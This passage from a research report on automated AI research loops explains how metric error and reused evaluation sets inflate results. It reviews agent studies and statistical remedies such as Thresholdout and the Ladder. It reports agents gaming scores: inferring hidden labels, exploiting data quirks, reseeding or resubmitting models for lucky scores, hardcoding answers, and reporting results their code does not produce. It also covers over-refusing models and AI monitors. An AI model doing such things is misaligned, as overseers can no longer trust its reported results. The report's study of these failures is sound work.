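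To calculate the effect on selection, suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point in two pools of candidates. In both pools, metric error is unrelated to quality, averages zero, and also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The error follows a bell curve in the first pool and a heavy-tailed curve in the second (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation). Most errors are smaller in the second pool, but an error above +5 points occurs about once in 600 candidates, compared with once in 3.5 million in the first. The table gives the average true quality of the surviving candidates, in points above the pool average.

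| Candidates kept, by score | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.2 |

To reach the top 0.01% of the second pool, a candidate needs a score about 13 points above average. Quality that high practically never occurs, while an error that large occurs about once in 10,000 candidates. Nearly all the candidates in the top 0.01% therefore got there through error, and since error is unrelated to quality, they are ordinary candidates. In this pool, a loop that scores 10,000 candidates picks a worse winner, on average, than a loop that scores ten.

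*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting harder on an imperfect metric can eventually yield no gain in true quality. Let V be a candidate's true quality, X the metric's error and t the lowest score that gets a candidate kept. As t rises without limit, the average V among kept candidates, those with V + X ≥ t, falls back to the average among all candidates. The proof assumes that V and X are independent, and that V has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail than X. It also assumes that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them alone is almost always responsible. A companion theorem covers errors with very thin tails, such as those that follow a bell curve. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of kept candidates then grows without limit as t rises.

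The independence assumption matters most. Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to be violated in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening it don't work. If errors are independent of quality, selection can stop improving average quality, but it can't push it below the pool's average. Selection does harm only when changes that raise the metric also lower quality, as they did for the chatbot whose longer answers were worse.

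Gao and colleagues had already seen this kind of harm in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they optimized language models against a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score answers. According to a summary by Kwa and colleagues, true performance began to decline once training had moved the language model too far from its starting point. The usual precaution is to penalize that distance. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a language model can earn a very high average reward by very rarely producing a wildly overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before. Limiting the size of each edit in a research loop would have the same weakness, since one changed line can be enough to create a leak.

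They also tested two open reward models by looking at the distribution of rewards for tens of thousands of texts and by searching for texts with extreme rewards. The results were consistent with thin tails, though they expect that some future reward models may have heavy ones. I would worry more about research loops, where the candidates are programs.

A scoring bug gave one of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents perfect validation scores. Rare, very large errors like this one make the tail of the error distribution heavy.

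### Nine agents and one benchmark

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents studied how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. In AI safety research, this problem stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

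They scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap, and one percentage point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05.

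Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

Both figures come from what the researchers call a held-out test set. The agents could not read its labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it a validation set, which this report calls a search set. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The published results do not show how much of the 0.97 came from lucky seeds.

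Other exploits relied on how the researchers had built the data for two further tasks, which involved judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. On the maths task, an agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right, so it could do well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the programming task, agents grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran the programs against their own tests and used the results. In some runs, agents inferred a few hidden labels from the scores they received.

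Choosing the most common answer is a good way to solve maths problems. It counts as metric error here only because the goal was to find out how a weak supervisor can train a strong model. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, but none of them predicted the exploits that the agents found. They chose the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit, and they disqualified the exploits they detected.

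Limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit that still left the agents able to work, they budgeted their submissions more carefully and found the same exploits.

Testing on harder or unfamiliar items did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. Each task had a second test set meant to differ from the first, drawn from other data sets for chat, a harder competition for maths, and the harder problems in the same collection for programming. On maths and programming, the high-scoring methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the second set. For maths, this is presumably because the most common answer is still a good guess on harder problems.

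In a more demanding check, the researchers applied methods found on chat data to maths and programming, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on programming. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on programming, because it relies on the student's untrained guesses, which are much weaker there. The best method did about four times as well as human tuning on chat but only about twice as well on programming, so its chat score of 0.97 alone would lead a reader to expect too much.

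The last check was a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the longer account by Wen and colleagues, it was a different method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. Nobody has reported a production trial of the 0.97 method. The tested method needs the large model's own preferences, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted these poorly, having tried only one simple way. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the method, but a high search score did not lead to a usable gain at the first attempt.

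### Several benchmarks at once

A follow-up study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built its defences against metric error into the search. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

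1. The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for the same behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The loop's score was the geometric mean of these shares.
2. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.
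3. A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, who did not know that it existed.
4. After the search, an AI auditor held conversations with the trained model in scenarios that the auditor made up, and graded its behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. This audit tool is called Petri.

With a geometric mean, a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 63% and its geometric mean is 43%, so a loop using the geometric mean would instead keep a method that closes 60% on each. But luck on the weakest benchmark counts for more. For shares of 68%, 33% and 8%, a lucky rise from 8% to 15% lifts the geometric mean from 26% to 32%, while the ordinary average rises by about 2 points.

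For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the benchmarks used in the search also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The benefit persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the audits found safer behaviour in almost every case. Chen and colleagues chose which method to audit by comparing the leading methods on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark was a selection set for that choice. They did not use the audit to select anything, so the audit served as the sealed test.

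However, beating the untrained model is a weak test. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two behaviours, and the gains carried over unevenly.

| Method's rank on the searched benchmarks | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
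| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process. The best methods closed about 80% of the distance on the searched benchmarks for both prompt injection and deception. In the audits, the winner moved 86% of the way to the safest possible score on prompt injection but only 28% of the way on deception. The scales are not directly comparable, but the large difference suggests that the deception benchmarks measure less of what the auditor looks for.

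Almost all of the audit gain came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Methods ranked higher did only slightly better, and on deception the top-ranked method did no better than the median one. Gao and colleagues had found that true performance eventually declines, whereas this later result shows a plateau. Chen and colleagues present the plateau as an open question. Improving on the benchmarks may stop helping beyond a certain point, or models this small may be unable to behave much better. The gain may also be steady but look flat at the scale of the plot. Four methods per behaviour are too few to tell which explanation is right.

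### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the combination of benchmarks mattered by running a team of agents on prompt injection with only one benchmark in the score. They then tested the team's top-scoring result on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Did the agents optimize it? | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | yes | 70.9% |
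| Tensor Trust, extraction | no | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | no | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | no | 69.4% |

The method failed on two unseen benchmarks and succeeded on the third, InjecAgent, which is the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. If the operators had run the single-benchmark search and checked the winner only against InjecAgent, they would have concluded that it generalized well. One hidden benchmark is therefore a weak safeguard, because the winner may still fail on others.

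A larger version used requests that try to talk a model out of its safety training. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the distance on the team's own benchmark. On three benchmarks that a team had never seen, its winning method changed the score by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner raised the score on one unseen benchmark and lowered it on the other two.

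Refusing more requests of every kind was also an easy way to score better on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a separate check to reject models that refused too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80% of the distance on average, against 29% for those that passed. On another, the figures were 95% and 43%. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%. Without the check, the loops would have tended to select models that were safe but useless because they refused too much.

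### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' number is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues state that this biases it upwards. The four benchmarks average about 200 test items each, and the untrained model starts near 50%, so the noise in the combined score is roughly 3.5 points. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look roughly 9 points better than it is. Shared test items and real differences between methods would both reduce this bias. On harmful requests, the agents closed 67% of the distance and the best acceptable human idea closed 10%, so luck can't explain the lead. On flattery, the figures were 26%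 and 12%, so luck might explain a good part of the lead.

Apart from noise, the comparison also favors the agents because they could revise their ideas after every result, while each human had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw a score. A human idea that damaged the model's general abilities counted as zero, and its author could not repair it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They interpret it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine.

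### When the best total comes from a broken model

A metric can also fail because it averages over cases that should be measured separately. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The agent searched for one formula for the whole world, based on inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, and could not write rules for particular places.

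The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns. A formula that lowers the prediction everywhere therefore improves the overall score, but it also lowers the prediction in boreal (northern) forests, which do burn. In one run, the agent produced two versions of such a formula.

| Version | Overall score | Change in the score for boreal regions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
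| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

A loop that keeps the best score would have kept the aggressive version, which gained 0.0007 but ruined the boreal predictions. In this run, a separate program passed the regional results to a second language model, which rejected that version, and the run kept the gentler one.

The overall scores were effectively tied, since Srinivasan and Paragiri themselves consider a difference of 0.0007 to be within the noise, though they describe the overall score as pointing the wrong way. The regional scores then broke the tie. The example also depends on a judgment that gains elsewhere can't make up for losses in the boreal regions. That seems right for a scientific model, but the regional scores can't establish it by themselves. The clearest instance is a single run, and the researchers chose a task in which fixing one group of regions naturally damages another, so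 it is weak evidence of how often agents improve the metric but not the goal.

In a much larger campaign at Amazon, described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an agent to tune a system that sorts millions of books into nested groups, from broad to narrow. The score was a weighted average of how similar the books within a group are at the first three levels. The agent found that allowing more groups raises this score, because smaller groups contain more similar books. With enough groups, the deepest ones held a single book each, and the hierarchy was useless for browsing.

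The engineers restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre purity and typical group size all at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict, so no amount of tuning would have met them. The extra measures revealed this conflict, which the similarity score had hidden, but did not produce a better system.

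### Comparing the defences

Using several metrics helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the bell-curve pool from the start of this section, keeping the top 1% of candidates by one metric yields an average quality of 1.9 points, and a perfect metric would yield 2.7. Averaging four metrics with unrelated errors yields 2.4. If the four metrics share half of their error variance, the average drops to 2.1. Benchmarks that all reward refusal share an error, so adding another such benchmark would not help, but adding a check that penalizes refusal does because its error runs in the opposite direction.

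How metrics are combined also matters when errors are heavy-tailed. A method that uses an exploit to get a perfect result on one benchmark and closes 10% of the gap on three others has an arithmetic mean of 33% but a geometric mean of 18%. To win under a geometric mean, an exploit has to work on all the benchmarks at once.

Agents can't tailor candidates to a hidden metric or copy hidden answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of copying, in work on a program that detects which verses of the Quran someone is reciting. In the first study, OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers directly into its program in each of three runs. Two of these programs scored better than the reference answers themselves would have, because a couple of the reference answers were inconsistent. In the second study, the researchers added a hidden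 test set, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told the agents about the split, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized answers disappeared, but it is unclear which of the four changes was responsible.

A hidden metric becomes less reliable as an independent check when operators use it to make decisions. This happened to the hidden benchmark in the August study when it helped to choose which method to audit. It also happened to the audit in a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents used the audit as the score when training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released model on that audit, but the audit could no longer show independently whether the gain was real.

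Breaking a score down by region or group takes little extra compute, because the loop has usually calculated the parts already. But someone has to decide which parts matter, and scores for small groups are noisy. If a loop checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless changes will appear to damage at least one group. The boreal loss stood out because it was more than a hundred times the difference in the total score. A breakdown would be less useful for detecting losses of a few thousandths.

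Transfer tests apply a finished method to new data, a new task or a larger model. Of these defences, only transfer tests can catch an error common to every metric in the original setting, provided that the new setting does not have the same flaw. The harder maths problems in the April study did have the same flaw. The move from chat to programming was a better test because the researchers had built the two tasks from different materials. But as the production trial shows, a method that fails to transfer may have exploited its benchmark or may just have been poorly implemented in the new setting. Transfer tests also take a lot of resources, so operators can usually run them only on a few finalists. Wen and colleagues recommend using several domains and datasets during the search, then testing the resulting ideas on entirely new ones.

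All four defences judge a candidate by its results, but some exploits are easier to find by reading the candidate itself, which an AI monitor can partly do. In the August study, a monitor approved each method's code before training, and a second check after the runs flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three of its ranking, but no cheating method became a reported winner.

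A monitor finds more problems when it can see more of an agent's work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 research runs. A judge that read only the transcript found 64% of the problems that the experts had marked. A judge that could also open the code, logs and data files found 81%, because an agent may report a result that its own code does not produce. The second judge still missed about one problem in five, and the experts had defined in advance what counted as a problem.

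## How can one evaluation set be used many times?

Like a hidden benchmark, a search set becomes less reliable each time operators act on its results. Labelled data are often too expensive to replace after every decision, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse one set many times without letting the candidates adapt to it. Their methods address only adaptive reuse, and carefully rationing scores does not reduce metric error.

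### Why seeing the scores does more damage than trying many candidates

When k candidates are scored on the same n items, the largest error in any candidate's score grows roughly like √(ln k / n) if the candidates were fixed in advance, but it can grow like √(k/n) if they depend on earlier scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies the first error by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

The vote among random guessers, mentioned earlier as a worst case, shows where the second formula comes from. On 5,000 yes-or-no items with random labels, the scores of the k lists of random guesses have a standard deviation of 0.7 points around 50%. After the attacker reverses the lists that scored below 50%, the lists beat chance on these items by an average of 0.56 points, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

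With 1,000 lists, about 506 are right on an average item, instead of 500. That number varies between items with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right on 64% of items. The average excess over half grows in proportion to the number of lists, k, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √k, so adding lists makes the majority right more often.

| Lists of random guesses | Best single list | Majority vote |
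|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 100 | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| 5,000 | 52.6% | 78.8% |

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse a version of this attack that drops the lists below 50% instead of reversing them. They prove that it works even if the scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.4 points for 5,000 items. Kaggle, whose leaderboards they studied, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the attack. A simpler attack works when scores are exact. Someone who changes one answer at a time can see from each new score whether the change was right, so 5,001 submissions reveal all 5,000 labels.

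The vote needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all the random lists in advance and only the final submission depends on any scores. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that one such extra round is enough to move from the first formula to the second. A research loop could do this by accident if, after a long search, it combined its candidates into an ensemble weighted by their search scores.

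### Fresh data for every decision

According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the only approach known to be safe until 2015 was to collect new evaluation data each time a decision depended on earlier results. In a research loop, each round would get a new batch of items. All candidates in a round can share a batch because the loop proposed them before scoring anything on it. The number of batches needed therefore depends on the number of rounds, not the number of candidates. Operators can add used batches to the training data.

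The forest-cover loop, with 200 rounds and 2,000 examples per round, would still need 400,000 labelled examples. If the operators had only 50,000 and divided them among the rounds, each round would get 250. The score of a predictor that is right 80% of the time would then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, too large for the loop to detect a half-point gain.

Fresh data suits loops with few rounds, or systems whose users supply new labelled cases every day. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, splitting the data gave the smallest error for an analysis with two rounds and 400 queries in the first, but adding noise to the answers worked better for one with 400 rounds.

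### Noise and Thresholdout

Noise protects a search set because it hides the small advantages that an attacker would otherwise collect. In the example with 1,000 random lists, if the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score, the attacker often reverses the wrong lists, and the vote scores about 54.7% instead of 63.9%. With noise of the right size, the worst error grows only about as fast as k^(1/4)/√n. But a loop that isn't trying to exploit the set gets the same noisy scores, and 2 points of noise would hide most real gains.

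The theory comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics about people. It requires that replacing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any published result. If feedback from a search set meets this standard for each item, it can't reveal much about the quirks of particular items, so candidates built on that feedback can't fit those quirks closely.

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, uses noise more sparingly. It takes a training set, a search set that the analyst cannot see, a threshold such as 4 points, and a budget, and it handles each candidate as follows.

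1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the search set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the search score with a little noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Step 2 returns the training score, which the analyst could have calculated themselves, so all they learn about the search set is that its score is roughly the same. Thresholdout therefore uses up its budget only on candidates that have overfitted the training set.

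The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, which matters as much as the noise in step 3. With an exact threshold, an analyst could submit a series of slightly altered candidates, see when the reply changed from the training score to a search score, and work out the hidden score from that point.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no signal. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 search examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 (one standard deviation) in each. About 500 variables should pass this check by chance. The analyst then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier and scored it on the same two sets.

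With ordinary reuse, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had confirmed every variable on a second set, but that set also supplied the final score. The chosen variables have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the search set, and 500 such small advantages add up to 63%, as the random lists did. When the analyst could use the search set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

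In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. So the algorithm did not prevent real discoveries, at least when the signal was several times larger than the noise in a single correlation.

The formal guarantee allows the number of candidates to be exponential in the number of items, provided that few candidates overfit, but its constants are so large that it is weak in practice. For 1,000 candidates of which ten overfit, and a tolerance of 5 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 70 million items. Giving every candidate its own fresh batch would take about 2.1 million. With ten overfitted candidates, the theorem requires less data than fresh batches only beyond roughly 30,000 candidates. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less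 noise in their experiments, so their experimental results are evidence about the method and not about the theorem.

The original form of Thresholdout also fits modern research loops poorly. A large neural network may score close to 100% on its training data and much lower on anything else, so nearly every candidate would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds whatever the source of the first estimate. The operators could therefore let the loop score candidates freely on an ordinary search set and use Thresholdout to check those scores against a second, protected set. The budget would shrink only once the search-set scores were inflated by more than the threshold.

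### The Ladder

The organisers of a competition need an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt used this to design a rule, the Ladder, that releases much less information.

1. The evaluator scores the new candidate on the search set and keeps the score private.
2. If the score beats the best released score by more than a fixed step, say 1 point, the evaluator releases it, rounded to the nearest step.
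3. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best score.

An attacker who submits random lists now gets the same number back nearly every time and can't tell which lists to reverse. With a step of 1 point, the released score can improve at most about 100 times, however many candidates there are. Blum and Hardt's proof counts the possible sequences of replies, which are few because a list of the improvements is enough to describe a whole sequence.

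The table compares how the worst error grows under each rule with 10,000 items. The figures are in points and ignore constant factors, so they show rates of growth, not expected errors.

| Candidates | Fixed in advance | Exact scores | Noise on every score | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | no limit | 32 | 11 |

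The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than the one for noisy scores when the search is short, but it hardly weakens as the search gets longer. It covers only the best score so far, whereas the guarantees in the other columns cover every score.

The step is hard to choose in advance, because one that suits the early part of a competition is too large later on. Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new candidate with the current best item by item and requires a lead of one standard error of the difference, which is 0.4 percentage points for two systems that disagree on 8% of 5,000 items. A candidate exactly as good as the current best would pass about 16% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, since it does not correct for the number of candidates or for adaptive choices.

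They tried this version against the voting attack with 4,000 labels. Kaggle's rule gave a strongly inflated score. Under the Ladder, the inflation was no larger than the best of the same number of random lists would show by luck. The attacker in this test used only the lists that had improved the released score. Among 1,000 equally good candidates, only about seven or eight set a new record on average, so the vote included very few lists.

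They also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were within the noise. Contestants had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps with real contestants.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why reusing a test set often does little damage. People who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their best one already more or less follow the Ladder's rule, unlike an agent that reads every score and looks for patterns in them.

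### One bit per experiment

In the companion runs, Bertran and colleagues restricted feedback further by telling the agent only whether its new model had beaten the best one so far. Dwork and colleagues had already described a general scheme of this type, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the search set and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers.

Before the search starts, the operators set two limits, here 50 queries and seven improvements, and the search stops when it reaches either one. The operators can then calculate the error bar by counting.

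1. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat.
2. The agent's entire view of the search set, up to improvement number j, is the list of queries that brought improvements. The other j − 1 improvements fall somewhere among the remaining 49 queries, which gives N = C(49, j − 1) possible histories, where C(49, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49.
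3. If we hold the training data and the agent's random choices fixed, each history leads to exactly one model. Someone could in principle write down all N models before looking at the search set.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the 32-token summaries, the chance that any of the N scores is off by more than ε is at most N × 2e^(−2nε²). Statisticians call the multiplication by N a union bound.
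5. To be 95% sure of all seven error bars at once, each may fail with a probability of 5%/7, or 0.71%.

Solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2N / 0.0071) / (2n))

With 5,000 items in the search set, the error bars are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible histories (N) | Error bar (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
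| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

The number of histories grows 14-million-fold, but the error bar only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If the agent saw exact scores, each of the 49 earlier replies could take 5,001 values, and the same argument would give an error bar of about 20 points for the last model.

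The error bar grows only slightly with the number of queries but sharply with the number of improvements. With 1,000 queries, the last error bar is 6.4 points after seven improvements and about 11.7 points after 30. This is a problem for loops that run for weeks and make many small promotions.

For accuracy scores, Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter interval that accounts for scores near 100% varying less than scores near 50%. On CIFAR-10, where the final model was 94% accurate, the interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across their five classification tasks, the larger side of the final interval was between 1.0 and 2.5 points.

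Bertran and colleagues ran agents with one-bit feedback and agents with full scores three times each on all eight data sets. The one-bit agents did as well or slightly better on the sealed test set every time. With three runs per condition, the slight advantage may well be chance, but limiting feedback to one bit clearly did not hurt performance much. They suggest that their agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without a numerical score. A loop that makes small adjustments to a nearly finished system may need more detailed feedback.

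On the five classification tasks, scores on the search set and the sealed test set differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, which is within the intervals. But with test sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items, sampling noise alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 1 point, so the search set score for at least one task was probably a little inflated. The experiment can't show that one-bit feedback prevents overfitting, because the agents with full scores did not overfit noticeably either.

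Unlike the Ladder, this version has no minimum step, so a model that is ahead by a single item counts as an improvement. Among 50 equally good candidates, four or five would set a new record by luck. If the agent's changes are mostly useless, these lucky records can account for more than half of the seven improvements allowed. A minimum step would prevent some of them, and the counting argument would still hold.

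The intervals can show that a search made real progress overall. Because they hold for all improvements at once, two intervals that don't overlap show that the later model is better. But they are too wide for judging small promotions. An error bar of 0.3 points at the seventh improvement would require about 1.2 million items by the simple formula.

### Limits of rationed feedback

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that if a search set has n items, no method that runs in a reasonable time can use them to give accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions. The result relies on a standard assumption of cryptography, and on data with enough variables that the n items don't already cover most of the possibilities.

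In their proof, an analyst asks questions built from codes that publishers use to trace pirated copies. In each round of about n² questions, accurate answers reveal one of the hidden items. After almost n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole set and can easily ask something that the evaluator will get wrong. Encryption keeps the evaluator from learning anything useful from the questions. If the data have about n³ variables, even unlimited computing power doesn't help the evaluator.

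Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n² questions, which nearly matches what known methods can achieve. For 5,000 items that is 25 million questions, far more than any research loop described so far has used. The proof also assumes a malicious analyst who already knows the population. The Ladder avoids the limit because it does not guarantee an accurate score for every candidate. Operators who want guarantees for long searches have to answer fewer questions or answer them less fully.

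Leaks are a more immediate problem, because the counting argument assumes that the agent learns about the search set only through the permitted replies. A log file with the raw scores breaks this assumption, and so does a list of the items a candidate got wrong. For yes-or-no items, one such list reveals every label. Notes from an earlier run on the same search set are also a leak, so the error bars are invalid if a new run starts with a fresh budget but keeps the old notes. Anything a language model learned about a public data set during its training also invalidates them.

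The guarantees also weaken when several agents or teams pool what they learn. Blum and Hardt's simplest leaderboard gives each team its own Ladder and assumes nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their results, as the agents in Anthropic's April experiment did, would need about nine times as many items as a single agent.

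The one-bit scheme has the same problem, but the operators can reduce it by having all the agents use one evaluator. Suppose nine agents share all their notes, and each has its own budget of 50 queries and seven improvements on the same 5,000 items. A final model may then depend on all nine histories, and the counting argument gives an error bar of about 12.5 points. If the agents instead submit to a single evaluator that compares every model with the best so far from any agent and stops after seven improvements in total, the error bar for the 450 queries is 6.0 points.

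## How can a loop avoid accepting false improvements?

Before promoting a candidate, a loop can check whether it is better than the current system with a hypothesis test, the standard method for this. The test calculates how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if the candidate were no better. The loop promotes the candidate only if this probability, the *p-value*, is below a level that the operators fixed in advance, such as 5%. A lower level prevents more false promotions but also rejects more real improvements.

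### Comparing two systems on the same items

A paired test counts only the items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, because items that both get right or both get wrong provide no information about which system is better.

Suppose a candidate and the current system answer the same 2,000 items and differ on 200 of them. The candidate is right on 113 of these and the current system on 87, so the candidate leads by 26 items, or 1.3 points. If the candidate were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the one that is right on each disputed item, and the chance of it being right on 113 or more would be at most about 4%, so it passes at the 5% level. A test that treated the two scores as independent would give about 15% for the same lead, assuming accuracies around 80%.

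This is the *sign test*, a version of which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

### Testing many candidates

The forest-cover loop can test 1,600 candidates in a run. If all of them were exactly as good as the current system, about 80 would pass at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.003% per test. The chance that even one useless candidate passes is then at most 5%, no matter how the candidates' scores are correlated. In the example, the candidate would have to win 129 of the 200 disputed items, a lead of 2.9 points.

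The correction requires the operators to know the number of tests in advance. It also doesn't account for adaptive reuse.

### Looking at the evidence as it arrives

An ordinary test is valid only if the operators decide beforehand how many items to use. If they check after every item and stop once the p-value falls below 5%, each check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck, so too many pass. Stopping early is still attractive because a much better candidate shows its lead within a few dozen items. *Anytime-valid* tests allow early stopping because they remain valid however often the operators check.

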